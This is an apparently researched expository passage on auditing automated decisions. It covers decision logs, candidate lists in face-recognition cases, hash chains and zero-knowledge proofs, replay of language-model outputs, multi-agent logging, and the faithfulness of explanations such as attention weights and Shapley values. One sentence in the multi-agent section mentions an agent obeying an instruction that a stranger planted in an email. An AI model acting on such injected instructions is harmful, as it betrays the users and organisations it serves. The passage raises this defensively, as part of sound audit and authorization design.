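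The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, because she had been looking at her phone. It named Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor. The evidence on the operator came mainly from a camera inside the car. The planning data show that nobody intervened, but not what the operator was doing. The published timeline also gives no costs for the plans, so a reader cannot calculate how close the system came to choosing a different one. Because of a slight communication delay, the NTSB could not tell whether the slowdown began before the operator took control.

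### Alternatives that leave no trace

Uber's system never generated the prediction that would have saved the woman in Tempe, so an auditor searching the log for a good option with a bad score would not have found it. The system could have predicted a crossing from her movements if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it could not assign anyone the goal of crossing between intersections. Investigators could identify what was missing because they knew what had happened.

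When no accident has revealed the missing options, an auditor can list reasonable options before looking at the log and then check which ones are absent. The auditor can also run a slower and wider search on the recorded inputs. Neither method can prove that a list of options is complete. Motoura and colleagues note that in their setting, the number of possible hypotheses can be infinite.

Systems also generate options and drop them without logging them. Searching every combination usually takes too long, so planners abandon some half-finished options, which is called pruning. This can be harmless. If adding steps to a route can only make it longer, a half-finished route that already takes 45 minutes cannot beat a finished one that takes 40. But many planners use riskier shortcuts. Suppose a planner continues only with the two half-finished routes that are shortest so far. Three routes have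 taken 10, 11 and 12 minutes, so it drops the third. The first two end up taking 20 and 18 minutes, and the planner picks the one that takes 18, although the third would have taken 15.

If the log contains only finished plans, the choice of 18 over 20 looks correct. Logging every abandoned plan may be impractical, because there can be millions of them. A reasonable compromise is to log the pruning rule, the number of plans the system dropped at each stage, and the lowest-cost plan among them. A suspicious auditor can then repeat the search with a looser rule and see whether it finds a better plan.

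Listing too many alternatives is also a problem, because a long list makes a choice look careful even if some of the options could never have been chosen. In the braking example, suppose the system also considers swerving, with estimates of (5, 2, 0.1). Gentle braking has the same risk and is better on time and discomfort, so swerving loses for any non-negative weights.

Other cases are harder to spot. Suppose coasting is another option, with estimates of (5, 0, 0.3). It costs 8, only one more than gentle braking, and no other option is better on every term. Yet no weight on risk could make it win, because it beats keeping speed only if the weight is above 30 and gentle braking only if the weight is below 5.

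To test whether an alternative was real, an auditor can decide which weights and estimates could plausibly have been different, and by how much. The auditor then varies them within those ranges, reruns the selection each time, and checks whether the alternative ever wins. Coasting fails this test if only the weight on risk can vary. It passes if its estimated risk could have been below 0.1, because its cost is then less than 6. The result depends on the ranges, so the auditor should fix them before seeing the result and report both together.

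Checking past decisions takes less work. If coasting appears on the list in 50,000 decisions and the system has never chosen it, it probably isn't a real option, although it could still matter in rare emergencies. Neither check works directly on the alternatives that a language model mentions in its written reasoning, because there may be no cost calculation to rerun.

### An attempt to measure the value of a decision record

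Chernov compared the record from a prototype of Brain API with the log of an admission controller, a program that checks one proposed action and either allows or refuses it. The test used Gatekeeper, a library of rules for Kubernetes, which is software for running programs on many computers. For each of ten rules, Chernov took from the library one sample configuration that obeys the rule and one that breaks it. Brain API received both configurations as candidates, and the admission controller received one at a time. Chernov then asked which of six questions an auditor could answer from each record alone.

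| Question | Brain API record | Admission log |
|---|---|---|
| Was the request admitted? | Yes | Yes |
| Which candidate served it? | Yes | No |
| What else did the system consider? | Yes | No |
| Why did it reject each rejected alternative? | Yes | Yes |
| Was a compliant alternative available? | Yes | No |
| Can an auditor derive the decision again and check it? | Yes | No |

One system scored six out of six and the other two out of six. Chernov, the paper's only author, chose the questions, and most of them concern a choice among options. An admission controller receives one proposal and gives one verdict, so it has no alternatives to log. The scores therefore reflect the difference between the two kinds of system more than the quality of their records.

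Chernov considers the last question the strongest because answering it requires no judgement. He recalculated the winning candidate from the record alone, and the result matched the actual decision in all ten cases. He concludes that an auditor can verify a decision without the rules or the original inputs. This seems too strong. The calculation picks the highest-ranked candidate that the record marks as having passed, so it checks only the final step. If the system had wrongly passed a candidate that breaks a rule, the record would contain the wrong mark and the calculation would still match. To catch that error, an auditor needs the rule and the configuration, even if nobody has altered the record.

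The prototype also records less than the design calls for. Chernov defines a full decision record as including the request with its parameters, the versions of the rules, and the circumstances at the time. In the example he prints, the request appears only as an identifier, the rule's version appears only inside the text of the rejection, and the circumstances are missing. The reason given for the choice is a score of 2.00 with no breakdown by term, so an auditor could not tell a bad weight from a bad estimate. None of the six questions covers that breakdown or whether the list of candidates was complete. Chernov acknowledges that he did not evaluate how candidates were generated or ranked.

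### Candidate lists in face recognition

A face-recognition search also produces candidates and ranks them. Police submit a photo of an unknown person, and the software compares it with the photos in a database and returns a list of the most similar faces. The score usually measures similarity, so higher is better, unlike with a cost. An officer then decides whether to follow up on any of the candidates. The rejected alternatives are other people who might have committed the crime.

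This makes the list useful to a defendant. Suppose the software gives the defendant a score of 0.81 and the next two men 0.80 and 0.79, and the police investigate only the defendant. His lawyer would want to know about the other two, or, if the defendant was instead fifth on the list, that an officer skipped the first four. But this list, like any other, can only include options the system searched. If the culprit's photo is not in the database, he cannot appear on the list, and the software may still return the closest faces it has.

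In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court considered how much information about face-matching software the defence should get. Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024) reports that police investigating the 2019 armed robbery of a phone shop identified Francisco Arteaga as their prime suspect after software matched his mugshot with grainy surveillance footage. They had little other evidence, and Arteaga said he had never been to New Jersey. A lower court refused to make the prosecution disclose material about the technology. The appeals court reversed that order in an opinion written by Judge Mawla.

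According to Bloomberg Law's *Suspect nabbed by facial recognition wins right to inspect tech*, the prosecution had to hand over the software's design data, source code and algorithms, because Arteaga could use them to contest two eyewitness identifications. The court also found convincing evidence that people help generate the images and that no New Jersey court had found the technology reliable. This helps explain why a list of candidates would not have been enough. Such a list shows how the software ranked one set of faces for one photo, but not how often it ranks the wrong person first or what someone did to the photo before submitting it.

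In a later New Jersey murder case, the State of New Jersey (2026) says that it gave the defendant, Tybear Miles, the candidate list, the Instagram photo that police had submitted, and the investigation report. The dispute was over what else the defence should receive. Innocence Project (2025), in a brief with civil liberties groups, argued for disclosing information about the technology and pointed to numerous misidentifications. Fasciale (2026), writing for a unanimous state Supreme Court in *State v. Tybear Miles*, addresses the scope of this disclosure, so *Arteaga* is no longer the latest New Jersey decision on the issue.

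The prosecution's main argument in *Miles* was that face recognition was irrelevant to the case. In its brief, the State of New Jersey argued that none of the people who identified Miles had seen photos generated by the technology, and that an informant's tips would have led officers to the other witnesses anyway. By the defence's account, however, police fetched a mugshot of Miles after the software returned a match, and the informant then identified him from it. The two sides disagree about whether the investigation would have reached Miles without the search. Even a complete candidate list cannot settle this, because it covers only the software's part of the investigation. The police file is better evidence, because it should show who had named Miles before the search, and when.

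## Whether the record is complete, unaltered and repeatable

The NTSB reconstructed the Tempe crash from data that Uber had supplied. Auditors are often in this position, because the organisation whose conduct is in question usually keeps the record. How far they can rely on it depends on four separate properties:

- it was true when written, so each entry matched the facts it reports;
- it is complete, so it covers every decision and every field that the audit question needs;
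- nobody has altered it since;
- it is sufficient for replay, so someone can run the recorded input through the recorded version of the system and see whether the output recurs.

A record can be complete, unaltered and repeatable but still inaccurate. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) gives the example of a bank transaction that should get a fraud score of 0.85 but gets 0.62 because the software is working from outdated data. Because of the lower score, nobody reviews the transaction. If the log contains every field, nobody alters it, and an auditor replays the decision a year later, the score will be 0.62 again, even though the log's entry for the customer's recent activity was false from the start.

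The entry correctly states what the software received, so the auditor can't find the error in the log and has to compare the entry with its source, such as the bank's ledger. It may be hard to know which entries to compare. Solozobov points out that a false alarm usually leaves a trail of reviews and complaints, while a missed fraud looks just like a harmless transaction. False alarms can also go unnoticed if the people affected have no practical way to appeal.

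### Hash chains

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) notes that a log is an ordinary file, so someone can rewrite it to show events that never happened. Intruders often do this to hide their actions.

A hash chain makes such changes detectable. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short digest that is always the same for the same text. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts with the same digest. A toy function that shows the principle adds the applicant's score to the previous entry's digest, multiplies the sum by 3, and keeps the last two digits.

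| Entry | Score | Previous digest | Calculation | Own digest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 580 | 00 | 3 × 580 = 1740 | 40 |
| 2 | 612 | 40 | 3 × 652 = 1956 | 56 |
| 3 | 655 | 56 | 3 × 711 = 2133 | 33 |

Suppose an employee later changes the score in entry 1 to 610. The digest of entry 1 becomes 30, but entry 2 still contains 40, so an auditor who repeats the calculation finds the break. If the employee puts 30 into entry 2, that entry's own digest changes from 56 to 26 and no longer matches the 56 in entry 3. If the employee corrects entry 3 as well, the final digest changes from 33 to 43. (The toy function is easy to cheat, since a score of 680 gives entry 1 the same digest as 580.)

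After these corrections the chain is consistent again, so the auditor can detect the change only with a copy of the old final digest, 33, that the employee could not reach. With a hash chain, a lender therefore needs to protect one short number rather than the whole log. It could send that number every night to its regulator or to an external timestamping service, one of the options that Ojewale and colleagues suggest for their audit trails.

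Replaying a plain chain can't by itself show whether someone has removed entries from the end of the log, although Ojewale and colleagues also write that auditors can use replay to confirm that nobody has altered or truncated it. If the employee deletes entry 3, entries 1 and 2 still fit together, so the auditor needs the final digest or the expected number of entries. Replay also can't reveal decisions that the system never logged. To look for those, an auditor can compare the log with an outside record, such as the number of refusal letters the lender sent.

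Checking one entry in a long chain means working through all the later ones. Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, avoids this by using a Merkle tree to log AI agents' actions. The system calculates a digest of each entry, then repeatedly combines the digests in pairs until one is left. Proving that an entry belongs to the log requires only the neighbouring digest at each level. A log of 10,000 entries has 14 levels, so at 32 bytes per digest the proof takes 448 bytes, the size Zhang reports. The prototype handled about 400 actions a second, with a median delay below 1.3 milliseconds, so speed is unlikely to be a reason not to keep such a log.

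Zhang's system doesn't protect the log from someone with full control of the computer, who can stop the program, edit the stored entries and rebuild the tree. The system is meant for people who run agents on their own machines, so the owner has that control. The log can also be wrong from the start, because when an agent runs a program, the system copies into the log a digest submitted by whoever requested the action.

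### Proving that one secret rule applied to everyone

A firm may want to show that it applies the same rule to everyone without publishing the rule. SCHUFA might have wanted this when it called its weights a trade secret. Kroll and colleagues propose two cryptographic tools for doing this.

A commitment lets the lender record the contents of its table of points publicly without revealing them. The lender combines the table with a long random number, called the opening key, and publishes the digest of the two. The key prevents outsiders from guessing the contents by trying likely tables until one gives the right digest. Publishing the digest in a newspaper or an official gazette fixes its date. In a later dispute, the lender gives a court the table and the key, and the court recalculates the digest. A match proves that the lender had exactly this table on the day of publication, but not that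 the lender ever used it.

The lender could also refuse to open the envelope, or claim to have lost the key. The court would know that something was wrong, but not what. Kroll and colleagues suggest that the court might punish the lender and assume the worst about the contents.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that the lender not only has a rule but used it. For each decision, the lender publishes a commitment A to the table, a commitment B to the applicant's data and a commitment C to the result. It then proves that the table in A, applied to the data in B, gives the result in C, without revealing the table, the data or the result. If the proofs for all applicants refer to the same A, anyone can see that the lender applied the same rule to everyone.

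It may seem impossible to prove a calculation without showing the numbers, but some commitments make it fairly simple for sums. The lender commits to a number x by publishing gˣhʳ, where g and h are public and r is random, with all the arithmetic done modulo a large prime. Multiplying commitments adds the numbers inside them:

(g¹⁸⁰hᵃ) × (g²¹⁰hᵇ) × (g¹⁹⁰hᶜ) = g⁵⁸⁰hᵃ⁺ᵇ⁺ᶜ

Anyone can multiply the three commitments on the left and check that the product equals the lender's commitment to the total, without learning that the points were 180, 210 and 190. A full proof must also show, for example, that each number comes from the table and that the total is below the cutoff.

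| Technique | What a successful check proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain | These entries are the ones behind the final digest that the auditor holds | Whether the system logged every decision |
| Commitment | The firm had exactly this rule when it published the digest | Whether the firm used the rule |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed rule, applied to the committed data, gives the committed result | Whether the rule is lawful |

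None of these techniques shows that an entry was true when written. If an applicant's file contains somebody else's missed payment, the proof is still valid, because the rule does require refusing an applicant with that file.

Even a rule applied to everyone can single out an individual by adding weight to a particular combination of postcode, gender and birth month. Kroll and colleagues therefore want organisations to commit to a rule before they know whom it will affect. They add that a proof can show that the rule has certain properties, for example that a credit score would be the same if the applicant's gender were reversed.

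Kim (2017) replies in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* that bias often comes from wider social processes and not from the code, so technical tools cannot guarantee that a system is unbiased. The invented scorecard that gives points for district supports this argument, because it would pass a test that switches each applicant's group and still refuse far more people from one group than from the other.

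### Proofs for large models

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that making a proof typically takes at least 1,000 times as much work as the calculation being proved. This hardly matters for a scorecard that adds up twelve numbers. But a language model does billions of multiplications for each token (a word or part of a word), so the extra work needed for proofs has been the main obstacle.

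zkLLM, a system from 2024 that keeps the model's weights secret, is a common point of comparison. Its developers reported 803 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) tested a version of the public code on different hardware and got 47.8 seconds per layer, or about 25.5 minutes for 32 layers. Checking a proof takes only milliseconds to seconds in the published systems that *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* compares, so the burden falls almost entirely on the firm that makes the proof.

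*Sable* (2026) presents a newer system that is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token. It takes roughly 0.02 seconds per token for a 32-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.39 seconds for zkLLM on a 13-billion-parameter one. Some of the gain comes from a better graphics processor. Sable also does not yet offer zero knowledge, so it would not suit a lender that wants to keep its model secret. But *Sable* cites another system, FlashProve, that does offer it and takes a similar amount of time per active parameter.

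*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reports proving times of about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token across published systems, so a proof for 500 tokens takes between 10 seconds and 7.5 minutes. Some set-ups are much slower. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), a proof for only 16 tokens on ordinary processors took 104 seconds for the smallest version of GPT-2, an old and tiny model by current standards, and 526 seconds for the large version. A bank could probably generate a proof for each mortgage decision, but not for every message its chat assistant sends.

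Anchuri and colleagues propose a much faster check that covers only part of the calculation. The firm commits to every intermediate value in the network. The auditor picks a random value in the output layer, asks for the values and weights that feed into it, and checks the arithmetic. The auditor then picks one of those values at random and does the same, layer by layer, back to the input. Proving takes milliseconds instead of minutes. The check reveals some of the values, and it only gives evidence that the firm did not substitute a model that behaves quite differently. That would still help against a firm that shows auditors an unbiased model and uses a biased one on customers. If each check had a 10 percent chance of catching the substitution, 50 independent checks would have a 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5 percent, chance of catching it. The method is less useful in a dispute about one decision.

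*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) takes a related approach, proving a random selection of layers, and applies it to a 70-billion-parameter model, though with only one run at that size. Researchers are also working on proofs about how a firm trained a model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times for models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. Each figure is the sum of separate measurements for each operation, and the test data was a single synthetic sequence of 512 tokens, so the results give little indication of how long it would take to prove a complete training run.

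### What replay requires

Replay is a simpler way to check a calculation if the auditor may see the system. For a scorecard, the auditor needs the applicant's data, the table of points and the cutoff. A language model that assesses applications requires more:

| What to store | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The input as the system received it | The source database has changed since |
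| The exact version of the model and the surrounding software | The provider has updated the model under the same name |
| The full prompt, including the firm's standing instructions | The auditor tests the application with different instructions |
| The text of any documents the system retrieved | A link now leads to a newer version |
| The settings, such as how much randomness the model may use | The auditor's run is more or less random than the original |
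| The random seed | The random choices come out differently |

Ojewale and colleagues list the core fields of a log entry: an entry number, the time, the system, the person or program that acted, the type of event, identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, details, the two digests of the hash chain, and an optional signature. The prompt and settings would go under details, or in a separate entry that the identifiers point to. To protect privacy, their prototype stores digests of users' requests and the model's responses, with at most a short preview. An auditor can use such a log to confirm that a copy of a request is genuine, but cannot replay the request unless someone has kept the text.

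The seed matters because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose a model gives "approve" a probability of 0.55 and "refuse" 0.45. The software draws a number between 0 and 1 and outputs "approve" if the number is below 0.55. If it draws 0.61, it outputs "refuse." The software calculates these numbers from a starting value, the seed, so an auditor who has the seed gets 0.61 again.

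Without the random seed, the auditor can hardly object to the result, because any possible outcome is consistent with the system's design. Kroll and colleagues add that an operator who controls the seed can rerun the program until it gives the answer the operator wants. They recommend taking the seed from a public draw or a trusted third party, and use the US visa lottery as their main example.

### Why a replay can still differ

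A language model can give different outputs even with the same seed, or with randomness switched off so that it always picks the most probable word. This happens because rounding can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and after adding the other 0.4 it rounds to 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, then adds 100 and rounds 100.8 to 101.

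Graphics processors split long sums into parts, and the order of addition can depend on the hardware and on how many other requests the server is handling. A different order can slightly change the result. If two words are almost equally probable, that can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text then continues from that word. For the calculations it proves, *Sable* avoids this problem by specifying every rounding step, so that only one result is correct.

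Solozobov says that multi-agent systems routinely give different outputs for the same request, but gives no rate. A rate measured on one model and server might not hold for another, so an auditor should measure it on the system being audited by replaying the same input many times. Suppose the log shows a refusal, and 100 replays give 97 refusals and 3 approvals. The logged refusal is then plausible. If the replays give 2 refusals and 98 approvals, the logged refusal could be a rare accident, but the auditor should check for a missing document or a wrong version number. If a log contains many such unlikely results, chance is no longer a good explanation.

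If 100 replays of an application produced 55 approvals and 45 refusals, this would matter to the applicant even if the log were perfect, because it would show that the decision was close to a coin toss. A single replay would not reveal this. Even 100 identical outputs don't show that the system is fully repeatable. If each replay had a 3 percent chance of diverging, there would still be about a 5 percent chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of seeing no divergence in 100 replays.

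### Decisions spread over several agents

AI agents, language models that use other software to carry out tasks, complicate this because one decision may involve several of them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the user who makes a request, the organisation that deploys the agent, an orchestrator agent that divides up the task, sub-agents that do parts of it, and the tools they call, such as databases and outside services.

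Suppose a customer asks her bank's AI agent to raise her credit limit. The agent, which runs on an outside provider's model, buys a credit score from an agency and sends her recent transactions to another company's fraud-checking service. The service returns "high risk", and the agent refuses.

| Who keeps the log | What the log contains | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | The request, the calls to outside services, the refusal | Why the fraud service returned "high risk" |
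| Model provider | The prompts, the model version, the outputs | What the bank did with the outputs |
| Credit agency | The query and the score | How the score affected the decision |
| Fraud service | The transactions it received, its verdict | The customer's request and the final decision |

Even if each log is accurate, complete for its owner's purposes and protected by a hash chain, the auditor would still have to piece the decision together from four companies' records. If the logs share no case number, the auditor has to match them by time, which is unreliable when clocks differ or the bank sends many queries at once. Replaying the decision is also harder, because all four companies would have to restore their systems to how they were on the day of the decision.

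The logs may also not show whether anyone had authorised a step. The bank's log shows that its agent sent the transactions to the fraud service, but perhaps not whether the bank allows this for requests about credit limits. Surapani and colleagues want systems to check permission at every tool call, taking into account who delegated the task and within what limits. They also want systems to record the source of the content that prompted the call. For example, an agent that reads emails may act on an instruction that a stranger put in one.

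Solozobov rates four kinds of system on whether they supply six groups of fields: the context of the decision, its logic, its thresholds, indicators of its quality, any override or escalation, and the timing and integrity of the record. Without extra equipment, systems with fixed rules supply five of the six groups, combinations of rules and machine learning supply three, machine learning with human review supplies one, and multi-agent systems supply none. Additional logging can recover part of the context and timing in multi-agent systems. Solozobov assigned these ratings himself and did not test them on working systems.

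His remedy is for each agent to record the task it received, the constraints it checked, the subtasks it passed on, its output, and an identifier that links the entry to the calling agent's entry. He expects this to partly recover four of the six groups, but he has not built it. He concedes that it would fail wherever an agent relies on another company's closed service, as the bank's agent does.

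Ojewale and colleagues suggest that the fraud service could give the bank a signed pointer in that situation. The pointer would identify an entry in the service's own log and include a digest and the model version, but not the entry's contents. If a court later ordered the service to hand over the entry, the court could check that the service had not changed it. This part is also only a proposal. Their Python library writes a single hash-chained log, with entries for training, approvals and live requests, and they report no measurements of its speed and no trials with auditors.

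Zhang measured a working system, but it covers one computer on which every action passes through the same program. It could record that the bank's agent called the fraud service and what the service returned, but nothing that happened inside the service. To record more, the bank would have to require shared case numbers and signed pointers in its contract with the service.

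## Faithfulness and why a complete trace may not explain

Suppose an auditor has a record of a loan refusal that is true, complete, unaltered and good enough for replay. It is tempting to think that such a record explains the refusal. The argument would go roughly as follows:

1. The system recorded every step of the calculation.
2. The output depended on the recorded steps.
3. A reader can tell from the record which changes would have altered the output.
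4. So the record explains the decision.

Recording every step is easy for a scorecard. In other systems, what counts as a step depends on where someone draws the boundary. The bank in the earlier example sees the fraud service's "high risk" as one step, although the service may have made thousands of calculations to reach it. Planners also drop options without logging them. A firm that controls its whole system can overcome most of these practical obstacles if it is willing to pay for the storage.

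It is harder to show that the output depended on the recorded steps. Some logged values go only to a dashboard, and even a value that a later step uses may make no difference to the output. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has been insolvent and anyone with a score below 600, and an applicant has an insolvency and a score of 580. Raising the score to 700 or deleting the insolvency would not, on its own, change the refusal. An auditor who changes one factor at a time would conclude that neither mattered, so the auditor also has to change both at once.

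For some systems, a reader with a complete trace cannot tell what would have changed the output. Suppose a lender uses a language model with 7 billion weights to refuse an application, and logs every multiplication. The model does roughly one multiplication per weight for each token, so a 1,000-token application produces about 7 trillion lines, most of them similar to 0.0173 × −0.482 = −0.0083. Reading one line per second would take more than 220,000 years. The refusal is perfectly traceable, since every number in the log comes from earlier ones, but a reader would learn almost nothing about why the lender refused.

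A computer could read the log despite its length, but the log only covers what happened with the applicant's original income. A different income would change a large share of the later lines, and none of them has a name that would help a reader guess how. Because each line contains a weight, an engineer who knew the network's design could rebuild the model from the log and run it again with a different income. But that would be an experiment on the model, and a copy of the weights would work just as well.

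So the argument holds for a scorecard, if the reader accepts that the main reason still depends on a choice of baseline, but it fails for a large neural network. To understand the network's decision, people need an account much shorter than the log. A shorter account has to leave things out, so it can be wrong about the model.

### What faithfulness means

For Jacovi and Goldberg, a faithful explanation is one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". They point out that this is not yet a formal definition, because nobody has settled what a model's reasoning process is or how to compare two of them. They find that researchers rely on three assumptions instead:

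- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method is then unfaithful if it explains two such models differently.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. A method is then unfaithful if it gives different explanations for nearly identical cases with the same result.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent. One can then test an explanation by deleting the parts it ranks highest.

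Jacovi and Goldberg do not necessarily endorse these assumptions, and exceptions are easy to find. Suppose everyone in group A lives in the North and everyone in group B lives in the South. One lender's model refuses members of group B, and another's refuses people from the South. The two models make the same decision about every actual applicant, but a good explanation should distinguish them.

They also argue that people should not judge faithfulness by looking at explanations, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They add that an explanation can help its users without being faithful. In their example, a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with these highlights, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model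 reached its output.

No explanation that simplifies a model can match it on every input, so Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness for a particular model, task or group of inputs. A lender, for example, might find it useful to measure how often the stated reasons are right for applicants just below the cutoff.

### Changing the cited factor

The main test of faithfulness is to change the factor that an explanation cites and see whether the output changes as the explanation implies. The letter to the refused applicant with 580 points cited a short time at the current address. If a longer stay would have added 20 points, bringing the total to the cutoff of 600, this explanation passes the test, even though a template added it after the decision. It fails if a longer stay could have added only 10 points. Passing does not make it the only good explanation, because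 20 more points for existing debts would also have led to approval.

It is not always clear what an explanation implies, however. Shanklin and colleagues compare several formal versions of the test, including these two:

Comprehensiveness = s(everything) − s(everything except the cited factors)

Sufficiency = s(everything) − s(only the cited factors)

Here s is the model's score for the decision it made. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the cited factors should lower that score, and sufficiency near zero, because those factors alone should give nearly the same score.

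Suppose an applicant has an insolvency and a missed payment, and the refusal letter mentions only the insolvency. Let s be 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval.

| Lender's rule | Comprehensiveness of "insolvency" | Sufficiency of "insolvency" |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse if either is present | 1 − 1 = 0 (fails) | 1 − 1 = 0 (passes) |
| Refuse only if both are present | 1 − 0 = 1 (passes) | 1 − 0 = 1 (fails) |

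Shanklin and colleagues prove that such tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, but they do not think one of the tests must be mistaken. A letter that just says "insolvency" could mean that the refusal depended on the insolvency or that the insolvency was enough for a refusal. Requiring an explanation to be faithful does not settle which is meant. An auditor who reports that an explanation is faithful should therefore state which claim the test checked.

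Researchers have adapted the test to explanations that language models write. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) use a second language model to change one concept in the input while keeping the text realistic. They then compare the concepts that influenced the answer with those the explanation implied were influential. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes showing an observer the model's answer, with and without its explanation, and asking the observer to predict the model's answer to a slightly different question. A faithful explanation should make the predictions more accurate. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, faithfulness tests rest on different assumptions, their results can vary between tasks and models, and how to validate them is still an open problem.

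Keeping the altered input realistic matters for scoring models too. If a tester changes an applicant's age from 50 to 20 but leaves a 25-year credit history in the file, the result may show little about how the model treats real 20-year-olds.

### The dispute over attention weights

Attention weights once seemed to be a readable part of neural networks. In many text classifiers of the late 2010s, the network turned each word into a list of numbers h, gave it a weight α, and made its prediction from the weighted average:

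α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ

The weights add up to 1, so a developer could colour each word by its weight and present the darkest words as the reasons for the prediction.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this practice. In one example, a network rated a film review as clearly negative, with a score of 0.01, and gave a high weight to the word "waste". They found a very different set of weights, concentrated on "was", that also gave 0.01. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the score by a median of only 0.006. They also compared attention with a measure of how strongly the output responds to small changes in each word. For film reviews, the average rank correlation was 0.37, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 would be none.

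They suggest that this happens because the network mixes information from the surrounding words into each word's numbers before it applies the weights. If three words have the values −4.1, −4.0 and −3.9 after this mixing, any weighted average falls between −4.1 and −3.9, so the prediction hardly depends on which word has the highest weight. In simpler networks that processed each word separately, the correlation for film reviews was about 0.65.

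Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had replaced the attention weights by hand, one text at a time. A real network computes these weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network, so perhaps no trained network would produce the replacements. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete networks to imitate the original network's predictions with different attention weights. This worked, but the new weights differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's did.

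They then gave the weights to a simple model that sees each word without its context. In detecting diabetes from hospital discharge summaries, this model scored 0.75 out of 1 with the original network's weights, 0.50 with an imitator's weights, and 0.40 with equal weights for all words. The original weights evidently contained real information about which words mattered. But on two sets of news texts, networks with equal weights did almost as well as networks with learned ones, so attention could not have explained much there.

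"Attention is not Explanation" and "Attention is not not Explanation" disagree less than their titles suggest. In the second paper, Wiegreffe and Pinter think that attention can be one possible explanation of a prediction, but they accept that different attention weights can give similar predictions for some tasks, and they caution against treating attention as the only faithful explanation.

Later results are also mixed. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that training an imitator did not produce different attention weights for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The problem may therefore be worse in simple classification. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) took four small language models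 of up to 3.2 billion parameters and increased the attention on punctuation and words such as "the" and "of" by 16 to 24 percent. They saw no effect on two models' predictions, signs of harm in a third, and mixed results in the fourth. They made the change throughout the network at once, so particular attention weights may still explain particular outputs. An auditor who finds attention weights in a log should at least change them and rerun the model before treating them as reasons.

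### Dividing an output among the inputs

Feature attribution does not require access to anything inside the model. It divides an output among the inputs, usually after the decision. A popular way to do this is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. For factor i out of n factors, it is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every set S of the other factors, |S| is the number of factors in the set, and v(S) is the output when the factors in S have the applicant's values and the rest have baseline values. In other words, start from the baseline, switch the factors to the applicant's values one at a time, and note how much the output changes when factor i switches. The Shapley value is the average of this change over all possible orders.

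Suppose a lender considers two conditions, a steady income and a clean payment record, and an applicant meets both. With only two factors, there are two orders, so each gets half the weight. If the lender approves only when both conditions hold, a steady income adds nothing when it comes first and 1 when it comes second, so its value is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5. If the lender averages the two conditions, a steady income adds 0.5 in either order, so its value is again 0.5. A third lender, which approves if either condition holds, gives the same result:

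| Rule | Output if neither holds | Output if one holds | Output if both hold | Shapley value of each condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve only if both hold | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average the two conditions | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Approve if either holds | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

All these values are correct, and in each row they add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the baseline. But if the applicant lost the steady income, the output would fall from 1 to 0 under the first rule, fall to 0.5 under the second, and stay at 1 under the third. A reader who sees only "0.5 and 0.5" cannot tell which of these would happen.

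This can affect refusal letters. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed selecting the reasons with the largest Shapley values. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short credit history and high utilisation raise the log odds of default by 4, but only if they occur together. Past delinquency adds 3 on its own, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method assigns 2 each to credit history and utilisation, so a letter with two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting the utilisation alone would lower the log odds by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the lender had the wrong utilisation figure, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

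Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone doesn't solve the problem. If either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty and the applicant has both, changing either one alone has no effect, so the method would attribute the penalty to neither. Shanklin and colleagues don't propose a replacement rule, but they conclude that anyone who uses the Shapley ranking for refusal letters needs to justify how it divides joint effects.

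Attribution methods can also give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) apply four methods to a neural network's prediction that a patient has diabetes. One method ranks family history highest, while another ranks glucose highest. SHAP and LIME, two of the most widely used methods, disagree on the effect of body mass index, which counts against diabetes in SHAP and in favour of it in LIME.

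### Attributions that hide the real reason

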